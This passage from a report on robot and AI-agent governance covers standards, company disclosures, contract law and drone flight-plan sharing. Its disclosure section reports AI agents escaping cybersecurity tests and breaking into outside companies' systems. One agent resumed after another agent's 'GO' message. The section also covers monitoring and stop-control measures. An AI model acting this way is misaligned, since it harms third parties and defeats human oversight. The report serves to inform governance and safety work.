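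The Machinery Regulation, for instance, requires some machines to tell their operators what they are "going to do and why". A maker might think that an amber light is enough, and an inspector might disagree. Suppose a European standard called for a screen that names the next movement and whatever prompted it. A maker that fitted such a screen would be presumed to meet the requirement. Because the standard is voluntary, the maker could still choose the amber light, but it would then have to show by other means that the light meets the requirement, which is riskier and more expensive.

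The presumption applies only to what the standard covers, so a maker that follows a standard on displays must still show that its robot stops safely. Neither IEEE 7001 nor VDA 5050 gives a maker the presumption by itself, because neither comes from one of the three European bodies, but those bodies could adopt or adapt them.

A legislature can also make a standard compulsory by writing it into law. This gives everyone the same message format, but the law may then fall behind the standard. VDA explains that a new major version of its interface typically breaks compatibility with the old one. A law that named version 2 could therefore require a warehouse to keep using it after its suppliers had moved to version 3.

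Fosch Villaronga and Golia explain that even where the law doesn't mention standards, courts can use them to interpret general terms such as "good faith" or "best practices". If most pavement robots shared their plans in a common format, a pedestrian's lawyer could argue that a maker had fallen below normal practice if its robot didn't, but that argument isn't available until such a format exists.

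### Who writes the standards?

Who sits on a private standards committee matters once its standards can determine whether a product is legal. Fosch Villaronga and Golia argue that standards for robots largely reflect industry's interests. The process may be formally open, but companies have the technical knowledge and the money to send people to meetings for years, which consumer groups, human rights organisations and the governments of poorer countries mostly lack.

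Their main example is ISO 13482, a 2014 safety standard for personal care robots. It covers physical hazards, such as those from a robot's shape, movements and energy supply. It doesn't define "personal care", and it leaves special requirements for children, older people and pregnant women to possible future editions. It also disregards psychological harm, such as the distress a companion robot might cause a lonely person.

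The standard also created a category of non-medical exoskeletons, wearable frames that help people walk, which was useful to companies but not obviously good for patients. According to Fosch Villaronga and Golia, some companies sought certification under the standard because its requirements were looser than those for medical devices. They read a 2017 EU regulation as closing this route by making devices with both medical and non-medical purposes meet both sets of requirements.

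They also have doubts about enforcement. They say certification agencies often don't check the product or the process properly, and bear no responsibility if they get it wrong. They also object that people have to pay to read many of the standards that affect them.

The last complaint doesn't apply to the two most detailed standards discussed here, IEEE 7001 and VDA 5050, which are both free to read. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to standards that carry the presumption of conformity.

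More broadly, legislatures don't obviously do better, and Fosch Villaronga and Golia themselves supply much of the evidence. They accept that state law can't fully cope with a technology that crosses borders and that legislators don't understand well. In 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on robots that referred to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and called for "reversibility", meaning that users should be able to undo a robot's last actions. Some actions, such as knocking someone over, are hard to undo. Industry also influences legislation. Starship, which makes delivery robots, helped Virginia write its law on them.

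There is also a practical argument for letting committees of engineers write standards. A message format is useful only if competitors adopt it, and they are more likely to adopt one they helped write. Governments also find it cheaper to adopt a standard that companies already use than to write their own, which would be worse.

This reply is convincing for data formats but weaker for rules about who gives way. How a robot should encode its position is a technical question, and hardly anyone outside the industry has a stake in the answer. But the public does have a stake in whether a delivery robot or a person in a wheelchair should give way on a narrow pavement.

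Fosch Villaronga and Golia would keep private standards but give consumers, patients and other affected people a formal place in the committees that write them. They would also let people sue companies that break standards they claim to follow, and governments could publish lists of companies that follow none. Their most interesting proposal would let a company cite a standard in its defence in court only if affected outsiders had helped to write it or its content respected fundamental rights. That would give committees a reason to invite outsiders, although a company might not find out until a trial whether its standard met these conditions.

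The working groups behind VDA 5050 held a public consultation on version 3.0 on GitHub, a website used mainly by programmers. VDA (2026) says it ran until early February and produced a great deal of constructive feedback. Consulting this way may be adequate for a warehouse, where the people at risk are mostly employees whose employer chose the robots. If delivery firms wrote a similar standard for pavements, they would have good reason to agree on a message that settles which robot goes through a doorway first, but less reason to add a signal that tells a pedestrian which way the robot is about to turn, unless someone who took part in the drafting asked for it.

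## What do companies disclose and build without being compelled?

Standards committees have worked out ways for a machine to identify itself, report its plans or obey an order to stop. Where no law or contract requires these features, each company decides whether to build them and what to tell outsiders. AI agents show how companies use that freedom, because few laws covered them when they came onto the market and researchers have examined the main products one by one.

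### Thirty agents, 45 facts about each

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers had made public about 30 AI agents available at the end of 2025, chosen from 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to be able to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal in several steps, change things outside the conversation and handle varied tasks. It also had to be a finished product open to the public, and either the agent or its developer had to be prominent. A developer worth $1 billion met that last requirement. The 30 are made up of 12 chat assistants that can use tools, five agents that operate a browser, computer or phone, and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents for jobs such as sales and customer support.

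The researchers looked for 45 facts about each agent, including who is responsible for it, what it may do without approval, how it identifies itself to websites and how a user can stop it. They relied on public material and gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. They received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

| What the researchers found in public documents | Agents, out of 30 |
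|---|---|
| A reference to a general AI safety framework | 15 |
| A safety document about the agent itself, beyond the model it runs on | 4 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| Safety testing by outsiders | 3 |
| No stated default on telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
| Stable identifiers by which a website can recognise the agent | 7 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |

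For these counts, the researchers checked documentation but didn't test the agents' behaviour, so some of the 21 may tell people they are AI. But a business can't rely on a feature that nobody has described. The figures also predate the EU's disclosure duty for chatbots, so the count for that row has probably improved since.

Stop controls were the most common of these features, but four agents ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, a company could only stop all its agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A manager whose invoicing agent goes wrong would also have to halt the agents that answer customers, which gives her a reason to wait. Two of the five browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to step in before a task finished.

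### Promises and stop buttons

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models and opened it to public consultation. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to the trade publication THE Journal. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the code a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The 37-page code should guide models from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Nobody can check whether a model complies until Microsoft trains one on the code.

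A month later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that a company should treat a model like an employee with access to important systems, who may make mistakes or fall under someone else's influence. He therefore wants the controls on what a model can access and do to be outside the model, where it can't tamper with them. He also wants developers to keep a model's written reasoning readable, but warns that it isn't yet a reliable guide to what the model is doing. His rules include an emergency brake, meaning that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*).

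The draft code depends on training, whereas the brake should work even if the training has failed. The brake is also easier to check, because a customer can press it during a trial run. It is less reliable when several companies' agents share a job, because stopping one may leave the others running.

Nadella has a commercial interest in this argument. Microsoft sells Agent 365, which companies can use to monitor and govern their agents, whoever made them. Nine days after the essay, the company was promoting new controls for rogue agents, as *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports. This interest is a reason to look for independent tests of the controls, though outsiders can at least test a product that is on sale.

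OpenAI and Anthropic have made comparable commitments. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) recommends that agents can be turned off, and a framework that Anthropic published in August 2025 starts from keeping humans in control of agents. Some of these commitments have reached their products. ChatGPT Agent, for example, asks for the user's approval before sensitive steps such as paying online. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent in the Index for which Staufer and colleagues found information on all eight safety topics they checked. At the other end, Moonshot AI and Manus had published information on only one.

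OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed more about safety than most of their competitors. In the summer of 2026, the two companies had to decide what to disclose about their own failures.

### When agents left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that some of its models had escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nine days later, Anthropic announced that its models had reached the real systems of three organisations during similar tests.

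| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's incidents takes place. Nobody notices. |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent posting messages and getting internet access it shouldn't have. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that someone has broken into its systems. |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the break-in. |
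| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its own tests and finds three incidents. |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses them. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full technical report. |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that found a way to exchange messages, although the company had intended them to work separately. One agent paused because it doubted it was allowed to run code on an outside company's systems. Another then posted "GO", and the first continued as if someone with authority had approved. Other agents refused to take part. The agents were sharing their plans and reasons, but the people who could have stopped them weren't reading the messages, and no agent had the right to give another permission.

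Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents that began with a misunderstanding between the company and an outside testing firm. Anthropic's models were told they had no internet access, but they did. They mostly assumed that the real systems they reached were part of the exercise. One older model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped when it reached that conclusion. Anthropic notes that three isolated incidents can't establish that newer models behave better.

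Both companies had safeguards that they hadn't applied to these tests, much as Knight Capital had a risk monitor that it hadn't connected. Anthropic ran the models without the monitoring it uses for released products. OpenAI scanned the written reasoning behind a large majority of its internal coding agents' work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI refined its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

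### What the disclosures led to

Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, says it began its review because of OpenAI's announcement. It went through 141,006 test runs, stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day, and told the affected organisations within four days. The two it could reach at first had not noticed anything and might never have found out without the review. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a much larger search later brought the total to four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside firm. Anthropic now requires such firms to meet conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards.

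OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires monitoring for all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity by default unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Half an hour seems reasonable for an intrusion that unfolded over days, though Knight lost most of its money in about that time. OpenAI aims eventually to have severe alerts shut a system down automatically. Outsiders cannot tell whether staff keep to the 30 minutes, so they have to rely on OpenAI's commitment.

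Independent reviewers can make some of a company's account checkable by others. On the same day as OpenAI's report, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the incident. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to cover only the events of 7 to 13 July. The public therefore depends on OpenAI's own account of the warning signs it missed in May, though OpenAI does admit to them. Anthropic later signed a broader agreement with METR that covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with the investigators.

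In October, the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. It had judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that by early December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. In the United States, CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed both companies, seeking documents on safety incidents, among other things.

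The Commission may not be able to fine anyone, because the AI Act exempts research and both sets of incidents happened during tests before release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but some lawyers dispute that the Act applies to them. If it doesn't, voluntary disclosure will have exposed a gap in the law that legislators might otherwise have missed.

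### Why companies tell, and why they hold back

Demand from business customers is probably the strongest everyday reason for disclosure. In the Index, five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance with a business standard, such as ISO 27001 on information security, while ten had no documented AI safety framework. This is likely because purchasing departments routinely ask for security certificates but seldom ask for a safety test of the agent. HubSpot lists several certifications for its Breeze agents and mentions that an outside firm tried to break into them, but doesn't publish the results. If more customers asked how to stop a single agent, more developers would presumably document how. Insurers could have a similar effect.

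A company can also protect its reputation by giving its own account first. Anthropic's announcement listed ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI for helping with the investigation and added that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

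Companies may also hope that good voluntary practice will persuade legislators not to regulate them, or to write their existing practices into law. Nadella's essay calls for industry standards where existing ones fall short, and a company that already sells the controls would benefit from such standards. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement prompted fresh calls for curbs on AI, so the hope looks doubtful in this case.

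Liability is the most obvious reason for a company to withhold information. An honest account of missed warnings is useful to a regulator deciding on a fine and to anyone thinking of suing, so the company responsible tends to publish less than the company it harmed. A week after OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face had released a 23-page report on the break-in, while OpenAI had published seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI's full report took another four weeks. Part of that delay was surely necessary, since an investigation takes time and a hasty account may be wrong.

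Details can also help rivals copy a product or help attackers repeat a break-in. Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the rest for now to protect the organisations affected. This is a good reason for delay but also a convenient one, because outsiders can't judge how much of the withheld material is sensitive. Giving a reviewer such as METR full access partly solves the problem.

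### Faster than law, but not always there

Supporters of voluntary practice say it moves faster than law, and the evidence from 2026 supports them. Anthropic published its findings nine days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had described its 30-minute rule within 36 days. The Commission's requests for information became public after about twelve weeks, though the AI Office had no enforcement powers until 2 August. California's law on stalled robotaxis won't apply until 2028.

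A company can disclose only what it has noticed, and Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest incident. OpenAI had a warning in late May that didn't reach the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July. A legal reporting deadline wouldn't have shortened either delay unless the law also required companies to monitor their tests.

Critics say that voluntary disclosure fails when it would hurt the company. OpenAI's announcement is weak evidence against this, because Hugging Face had already made the break-in public and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI anyway. Anthropic's is stronger evidence, because the organisations it had harmed hadn't noticed. But Anthropic was able to admit to its incidents just after a rival had admitted to something worse, and hiding them would have looked terrible if they had come out later. Cruise had no such advantage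 in 2023, and it left the dragging out of its first reports. Companies that are open about a failure also sometimes omit awkward details. Waymo explained its blackout at length but gave regulators no figures for how long its cars had stood still. It is impossible to know how many AI companies have found similar incidents and said nothing, so these two disclosures can't settle the argument.

The way agents identify themselves to websites is a better test, because a shop can block an agent it recognises, and the company faces that risk every day. Of the 30 agents in the Index, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers, and Browser Use advertised that its agent could browse "like a human". Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant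 works like a human one when it fetches something for its user.

Perplexity is right that a shop could use identification to shut out agents that compare its prices with a rival's. But the shop also needs to know which company to call when an agent places the same order 500 times. A developer that identifies its agent risks losing access to sites that let a competitor's disguised agent through. A rule that bound every developer would remove that disadvantage, but the EU's duty to disclose doesn't cover dealings between machines.

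## What can contracts secure?

A shop can write its own disclosure rule into the terms that customers accept. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves with a short text label in the requests they send to its website (Deutscher, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent from shopping on users' behalf*). Perplexity declined to use such a label for Comet, its browser with a built-in assistant that can shop for the user. The resulting lawsuit shows how much protection such a term gives a shop when the other side ignores it.

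### Amazon v. Perplexity

The two companies had already clashed in November 2024, when Perplexity was placing orders through Amazon accounts it managed. Kaba (2025), Amazon's lawyer, says in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies had agreed on terms. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's assistant shopping there disguised as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August. According to its complaint, described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity released within 24 hours a version that evaded the barrier.

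Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Perplexity could be right, since an agent that goes straight to the cheapest kettle skips the advertisements, but Amazon also has a legitimate interest in knowing who is logging in to its customers' accounts.

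Amazon complained that Perplexity had broken its terms, but sued under two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and its Californian counterpart. On 9 March 2026, a district judge found that Amazon was likely to win because Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission, even if the customers had given theirs. She issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and requiring Perplexity to destroy the data they had obtained. The order never took effect because the courts suspended it during Perplexity's appeal (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026, *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*).

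On 4 August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, vacated the injunction. Its reasoning depended on the route the data took. The assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser on the customer's own computer then communicates with Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* quotes the court's conclusion that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access, which means a person, and the court described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

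The judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could expose customers to criminal liability just for using an agent. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, since much of it was the claim that the assistant might not choose the best price or product. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity, welcomed the decision because large companies often use the CFAA to intimidate smaller ones that build helpful tools.

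The ruling makes hacking law a poor way to secure transparency, because the outcome depends on how an agent connects and hardly at all on whether it identifies itself. An agent that runs through the customer's laptop and poses as Chrome may be legal, while one that identifies itself but connects from its developer's servers after the shop has told it to stay out may not be. Muse, the agent Meta launched in September 2026, runs in a virtual machine separate from the rest of Meta's infrastructure, according to Deutscher's article. If that machine contacts Amazon directly, the August ruling may not protect Meta.

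### What remains of the terms

The court didn't decide whether Perplexity had broken a contract. The law firm Ropes & Gray points to a footnote that preserves Amazon's ability to restrict access through its terms of service, and to an earlier case in which LinkedIn enforced such terms. The company hiQ persuaded the same appeals court that collecting data from public LinkedIn profiles wasn't unauthorised access. The lower court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

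But the footnote refers to terms of service for Amazon's "users", and it isn't obvious that Perplexity is one. Amazon's contract is with the customer. If Perplexity never accepted the terms itself, Amazon may have to argue that Perplexity induced customers to break them, or rely on the promise it allegedly made in 2024. Amazon could also close the accounts of customers who use Comet, but few retailers want to penalize their own customers for making purchases.

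Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If that statement concerned the route the data took, the accusation could also revive the hacking claim. No court had ruled on the contract claim by 21 September.

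The evening before, Amazon had blocked Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon could block Muse without going to court, which is probably more useful to it than a right to sue. But Amazon can block only the agents it recognises. It recognised Muse, which it says doesn't identify itself, but a term that requires agents to identify themselves will be hardest to enforce against those that disguise themselves best.

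### Contracts that machines make

When a shopping agent completes a purchase, its user may never have seen the final terms. US law has long treated such contracts as binding. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, is law in every state except New York, which has its own. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the result. According to the drafters' commentary, people supply the necessary intention by programming and using the machine. A business therefore can't escape a bad deal merely because its software agreed to it.

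Section 10 deals with errors, and it gives more protection when a person makes the mistake than when a machine does. Suppose a customer orders 100 boxes of gloves from a supplier's program when she meant to order 10. She can undo the order if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. She must also report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the gloves, and not have used them. The supplier can't take this right away in its terms.

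That right doesn't apply if both sides are programs, but an agreed checking procedure can help. Suppose two firms agree that their programs will repeat every order back before accepting it, and an order changes in transmission. A firm that followed the procedure can avoid the erroneous order if the other firm didn't follow it and would have caught the error by doing so. Without such a procedure, the parties must rely on the rest of their contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

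Suppose a library's buying program had ordered *The Making of a Fly* at its peak price of $23,698,655.93. Section 14 would allow a contract to form even though nobody at the library had seen the price. Section 10 would do little to help the library, because the price arrived exactly as the seller's program had set it. The library would have to argue that the price was a mistake.

The Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* shows how difficult that argument can be. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange left too few orders in the market. B2C2's trading program then sold ether at about 250 times the going rate, using a fallback price its programmer had set for that situation. The buyers' side was also automatic. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal held by a majority that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2, under which completed orders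 were irreversible. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program and found that he hadn't set out to exploit a mistake of this kind.

Quoine could technically reverse the trades but had no contractual right to do so. A company that may need to reverse its customers' automated transactions should include that right in the contract and define when it applies.

The library would have a better argument under the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted in 2024. The model law has no force until a country enacts it. It attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system, unless the parties have agreed on another method. But the other party can't rely on an action if it knew or should have known that this person couldn't reasonably have expected it. A seller charging $23.7 million for a single copy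 of a book about flies probably should have known that the library couldn't have expected its system to agree to that price.

This gives businesses a reason to tell each other what their agents may do. If the library had disclosed that its agent could spend at most $500 on a book, the library could easily show that the seller should have known something was wrong. The model law leaves other legal duties to disclose information in place but adds none of its own, so two firms that want their agents to state whom they represent and how much they can spend have to agree on it themselves. Protocols that could carry this information already exist.

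### Contracts that carry themselves out

Some agreements can also be carried out automatically by a smart contract, a program, often on a blockchain, that acts when certain conditions are met. For example, it can release a robot's data whenever a payment arrives. If the condition contains an error, the program can repeat a wrong transaction until somebody stops it.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires that smart contracts carrying out data-sharing agreements can be stopped. Under Article 36, there must be a way to end further transactions, and the program must include functions that can reset or stop it. It must also be possible to archive the transactions and the code when the program is stopped, so that people can later check what it did. The article doesn't cover other smart contracts, such as one that pays a cleaning company by the hour.

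The 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change Article 36, but in November 2025 the European Commission had proposed deleting it in a separate bill. Buyers therefore shouldn't rely on the article. They can ask for a stop function in their own contracts, which would still require it if the article were repealed.

### A hospital with two kinds of robot

Suppose a hospital buys delivery robots from one firm and cleaning robots from another. The firms have no contract with each other, so the hospital needs matching promises from both. In plain words, it could attach these clauses to each contract:

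1. *Status.* While it is on, each robot reports its identity, position, speed, next move and any faults to the hospital's system at least once a second. The hospital may share these reports with the other supplier's robots.
2. *Logs.* Each robot keeps its clock within a tenth of a second of the hospital's. It records what it sensed, what messages it received, what it decided and why. It saves the minute before and after any collision, alarm or sudden stop, including one by another robot within five metres, and the supplier keeps these records for a year.
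3. *Updates.* The supplier gives 14 days' notice of any update that changes how a robot moves, gives way or stops. The hospital may test the update alongside the other supplier's robots and refuse it. Urgent security repairs may go ahead at once, with notice the same day.
4. *Stop.* One control halts both fleets, even if the wireless network has failed. Robots first clear fire doors and bed routes if they can do so safely, and they report when they have stopped. Only the hospital's duty manager may restart them. Both suppliers take part in a monthly test.
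5. *Incidents.* After an injury or near miss, the supplier preserves its records immediately and gives the hospital readable copies within two working days. The hospital may show them to the other supplier, an independent investigator, the authorities and anyone who was hurt, after removing details about other patients.
6. *Payment.* Each supplier pays for the share of the loss that an independent investigator attributes to its robots. A supplier that can't produce a required log is presumed responsible until it proves otherwise. Access to records is free.

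Clause 2 limits clock error so that the two robots' time stamps differ by at most 0.2 seconds. A robot moving at one metre a second covers 20 centimetres in that time, so the logs should settle most disputes about which robot moved first. The five-metre rule stops a robot from overwriting its camera images when it has caused an accident without touching anyone. This rule depends on clause 1, because a robot may need the shared reports to detect that its neighbour has stopped.

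Clause 4 is the most difficult to engineer. A stop command sent over the network can't reach a robot when the network is down. Each robot could instead monitor a regular signal from the hospital and stop when the signal ceases. But then a brief network failure would stop every robot in the building, perhaps in front of a bed on its way to surgery, so the clause specifies where robots must stop as well as when. The hospital could also pay for a separate radio channel.

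Clause 3 exists because each supplier can test only its own robot thoroughly. An update might make the cleaning robot wait longer before passing an obstacle, which is sensible by itself. If the delivery robot also waits, the two may block the corridor until a porter moves one of them. A day's trial in a closed corridor would probably reveal the problem. Only the hospital can arrange one, because it owns both machines.

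Clause 6 can fail because of a sentence elsewhere in the contract. Suppose that a cleaning robot stops suddenly and a delivery robot swerves into an ultrasound machine, causing €80,000 of damage. The investigator attributes a quarter of the loss to the cleaning robot and the rest to the delivery robot. The suppliers then owe

0.25 × €80,000 = €20,000 and 0.75 × €80,000 = €60,000.

If the delivery firm's standard terms cap its liability at one year's fees, say €30,000, the hospital bears the other €30,000. The hospital should therefore negotiate the cap together with the clause on sharing losses.

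The hospital also needs someone to be responsible for how the two fleets work together. In the experiments with teams of AI agents, giving one agent responsibility for a whole medical program helped more than adding a group chat. The hospital's problem is similar, even though it isn't a team of agents, because each supplier can fulfil its own contract while the corridor stays blocked. The hospital could appoint its own engineer or pay one firm to integrate both fleets. Hiring a firm costs more but gives the hospital a single company to hold to account.

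### Model clauses and insurers' conditions

Hospitals can start from the EU's model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, which a group of procurement specialists updated in March 2025. One version is for high-risk systems, and a lighter one is for the rest. The high-risk version largely turns the AI Act's requirements, including those on logs, instructions and human oversight, into promises to the buyer. It also requires the supplier to help explain individual decisions and cooperate with audits. A hospital could use much of this version even if its robots aren't legally high-risk.

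The model clauses deal with one supplier's system at a time, though. They contain no common stop for two suppliers' machines and no rule for matching their clocks. They also leave payment and liability to the main contract. The hospital would therefore have to write almost all of clauses 1 and 4 itself, and most of clause 6.

Insurers may also want some of the same things. A liability policy typically requires the policyholder to take reasonable precautions, report changes that increase the risk, and cooperate when someone makes a claim. An insurer could add a condition that the hospital test its common stop every month. It would have more reason than the suppliers to check that the tests took place, because it would have to pay if the stop failed.

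Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 lets insurers give owners a reason to install safety updates without leaving injured strangers unpaid. The insurer of a self-driving vehicle pays the people the vehicle injures and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. A policy may exclude an owner's own injuries if they result from failing to install an update that the owner knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay an injured stranger but may be able to recover the money from the owner.

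The hospital's clause on updates could conflict with such a condition. If the hospital refused a safety-critical update because the delivery robots reacted badly to it in tests, an insurer might treat the refusal as a breach of the policy. The hospital should ask the insurer in advance to accept its testing procedure, and keep the affected robots parked until the supplier fixes the problem.

Insurance can also discourage transparency. Liability policies commonly forbid policyholders to admit fault without the insurer's consent, so a hospital that tells a patient what went wrong could put its cover at risk. Clause 5 is safer if the insurer has agreed to it beforehand. Some policies may not cover the robots' software at all. Since January 2026, the standard wordings that the data company Verisk supplies to US insurers have included optional exclusions for generative AI. These could matter if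 a robot uses a language model to talk to visitors or plan its work.

### People who never signed

A visitor who trips over a cleaning robot has no contract with its supplier, but the hospital can write some protection for her into its own contracts. Since 1999, for example, English law has allowed the parties to a contract to give an outsider the right to enforce a term, so the hospital could let injured visitors demand the logs under clause 5. Suppliers will probably resist, because they can't predict how many people might use such a right. Product liability law gives her another way to claim compensation, but neither route lets her stop the robot before it reaches her. The hospital could put stop buttons where visitors can reach them, though this would cause some false alarms.

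The problem is harder when two delivery firms' robots meet on a public pavement, because the firms have no shared customer like the hospital. The firms could sign an agreement with each other, but they would have little reason to give pedestrians the right to stop their robots, and pedestrians have nothing to offer them in exchange.

### Who gets to write the terms

Amazon can write a rule for every shopping agent because so many people want to use its shop. A small online shop could copy the rule into its terms but would have little chance of persuading Meta to change Muse. Similarly, a clinic that buys two robots will usually have to accept the supplier's standard contract. Large hospital groups can negotiate more, and smaller buyers can sometimes join them in a shared purchase.

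Law can also give weak buyers rights they couldn't have negotiated. The EU's Data Act entitles the user of a connected product to data that the product generates and the supplier can readily obtain, and lets the user have that data passed to someone else. The act also makes certain unfair terms on data unenforceable when one business has imposed them on another. A clinic could therefore obtain some of its robots' data even if the contract never mentioned it. But the right covers only data that the robot produces and the supplier can readily obtain, so it wouldn't require a robot to record the reasons for its actions or respond to another firm's stop button.

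Powerful suppliers can also use contracts to keep information secret. In the United States, some makers of electronic health record software included clauses that restricted hospitals from sharing screenshots or discussing faults in public. A hospital that discovered a dangerous display could have trouble warning others that used it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 barred makers of certified products from restricting communication about matters such as usability and security. A robot supplier could still write a similar clause. A confidentiality clause elsewhere in the contract could override the permissions in the hospital's clause 5, so the contract has to state which one prevails.

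### Making the promise count before an accident

If a supplier breaks one of these clauses, the usual remedy is damages, which are paid after a loss. The loss can also be hard to prove. A delivery firm that sends no status reports for a month has broken clause 1, but if nothing collided, the hospital may have no loss that a court would compensate. The hospital may get a court order making the firm comply, though that takes time and money.

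The hospital can give itself remedies that don't depend on an accident. It could reduce the monthly fee by a fixed amount for every day without status reports, as long as the amount isn't so high that a court would treat it as an unenforceable penalty. It could reserve the right to park a fleet that fails a monthly stop test and not pay for the idle days. It has the most bargaining power before it pays, so it could hold back a tenth of the purchase price until both firms' robots have stopped together on one command in its own corridors.

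## How do the four work together in drone traffic?

Around Dallas, Texas, several rival drone-delivery companies share their flight plans with each other before take-off, although they have no common customer to require it. They do this through a published standard, signed agreements with one another, and approvals from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Drone companies need to share their flight plans because a drone may fly miles from the person supervising it, who can't see whether another drone is coming. Most delivery drones also don't carry the collision-avoidance units that airliners use. The companies therefore plan routes before take-off that keep their drones apart, which engineers call strategic deconfliction.

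### From a route to a block of air

An operator files its plans through a service provider, a software system that it can run itself or hire from another company. ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), usually called F3548, sets out how these providers exchange plans:

1. The provider turns the flight into a chain of overlapping blocks of air. Each block has horizontal limits, a lowest and highest altitude, the earliest time the drone could enter and the latest it could leave. The margins allow for wind, navigation errors and late departures.
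2. The provider asks a shared directory which other plans are nearby. The directory holds only each plan's rough location and the contact details of the provider that manages it. It never misses a real overlap, but it sometimes lists a plan that is merely close.
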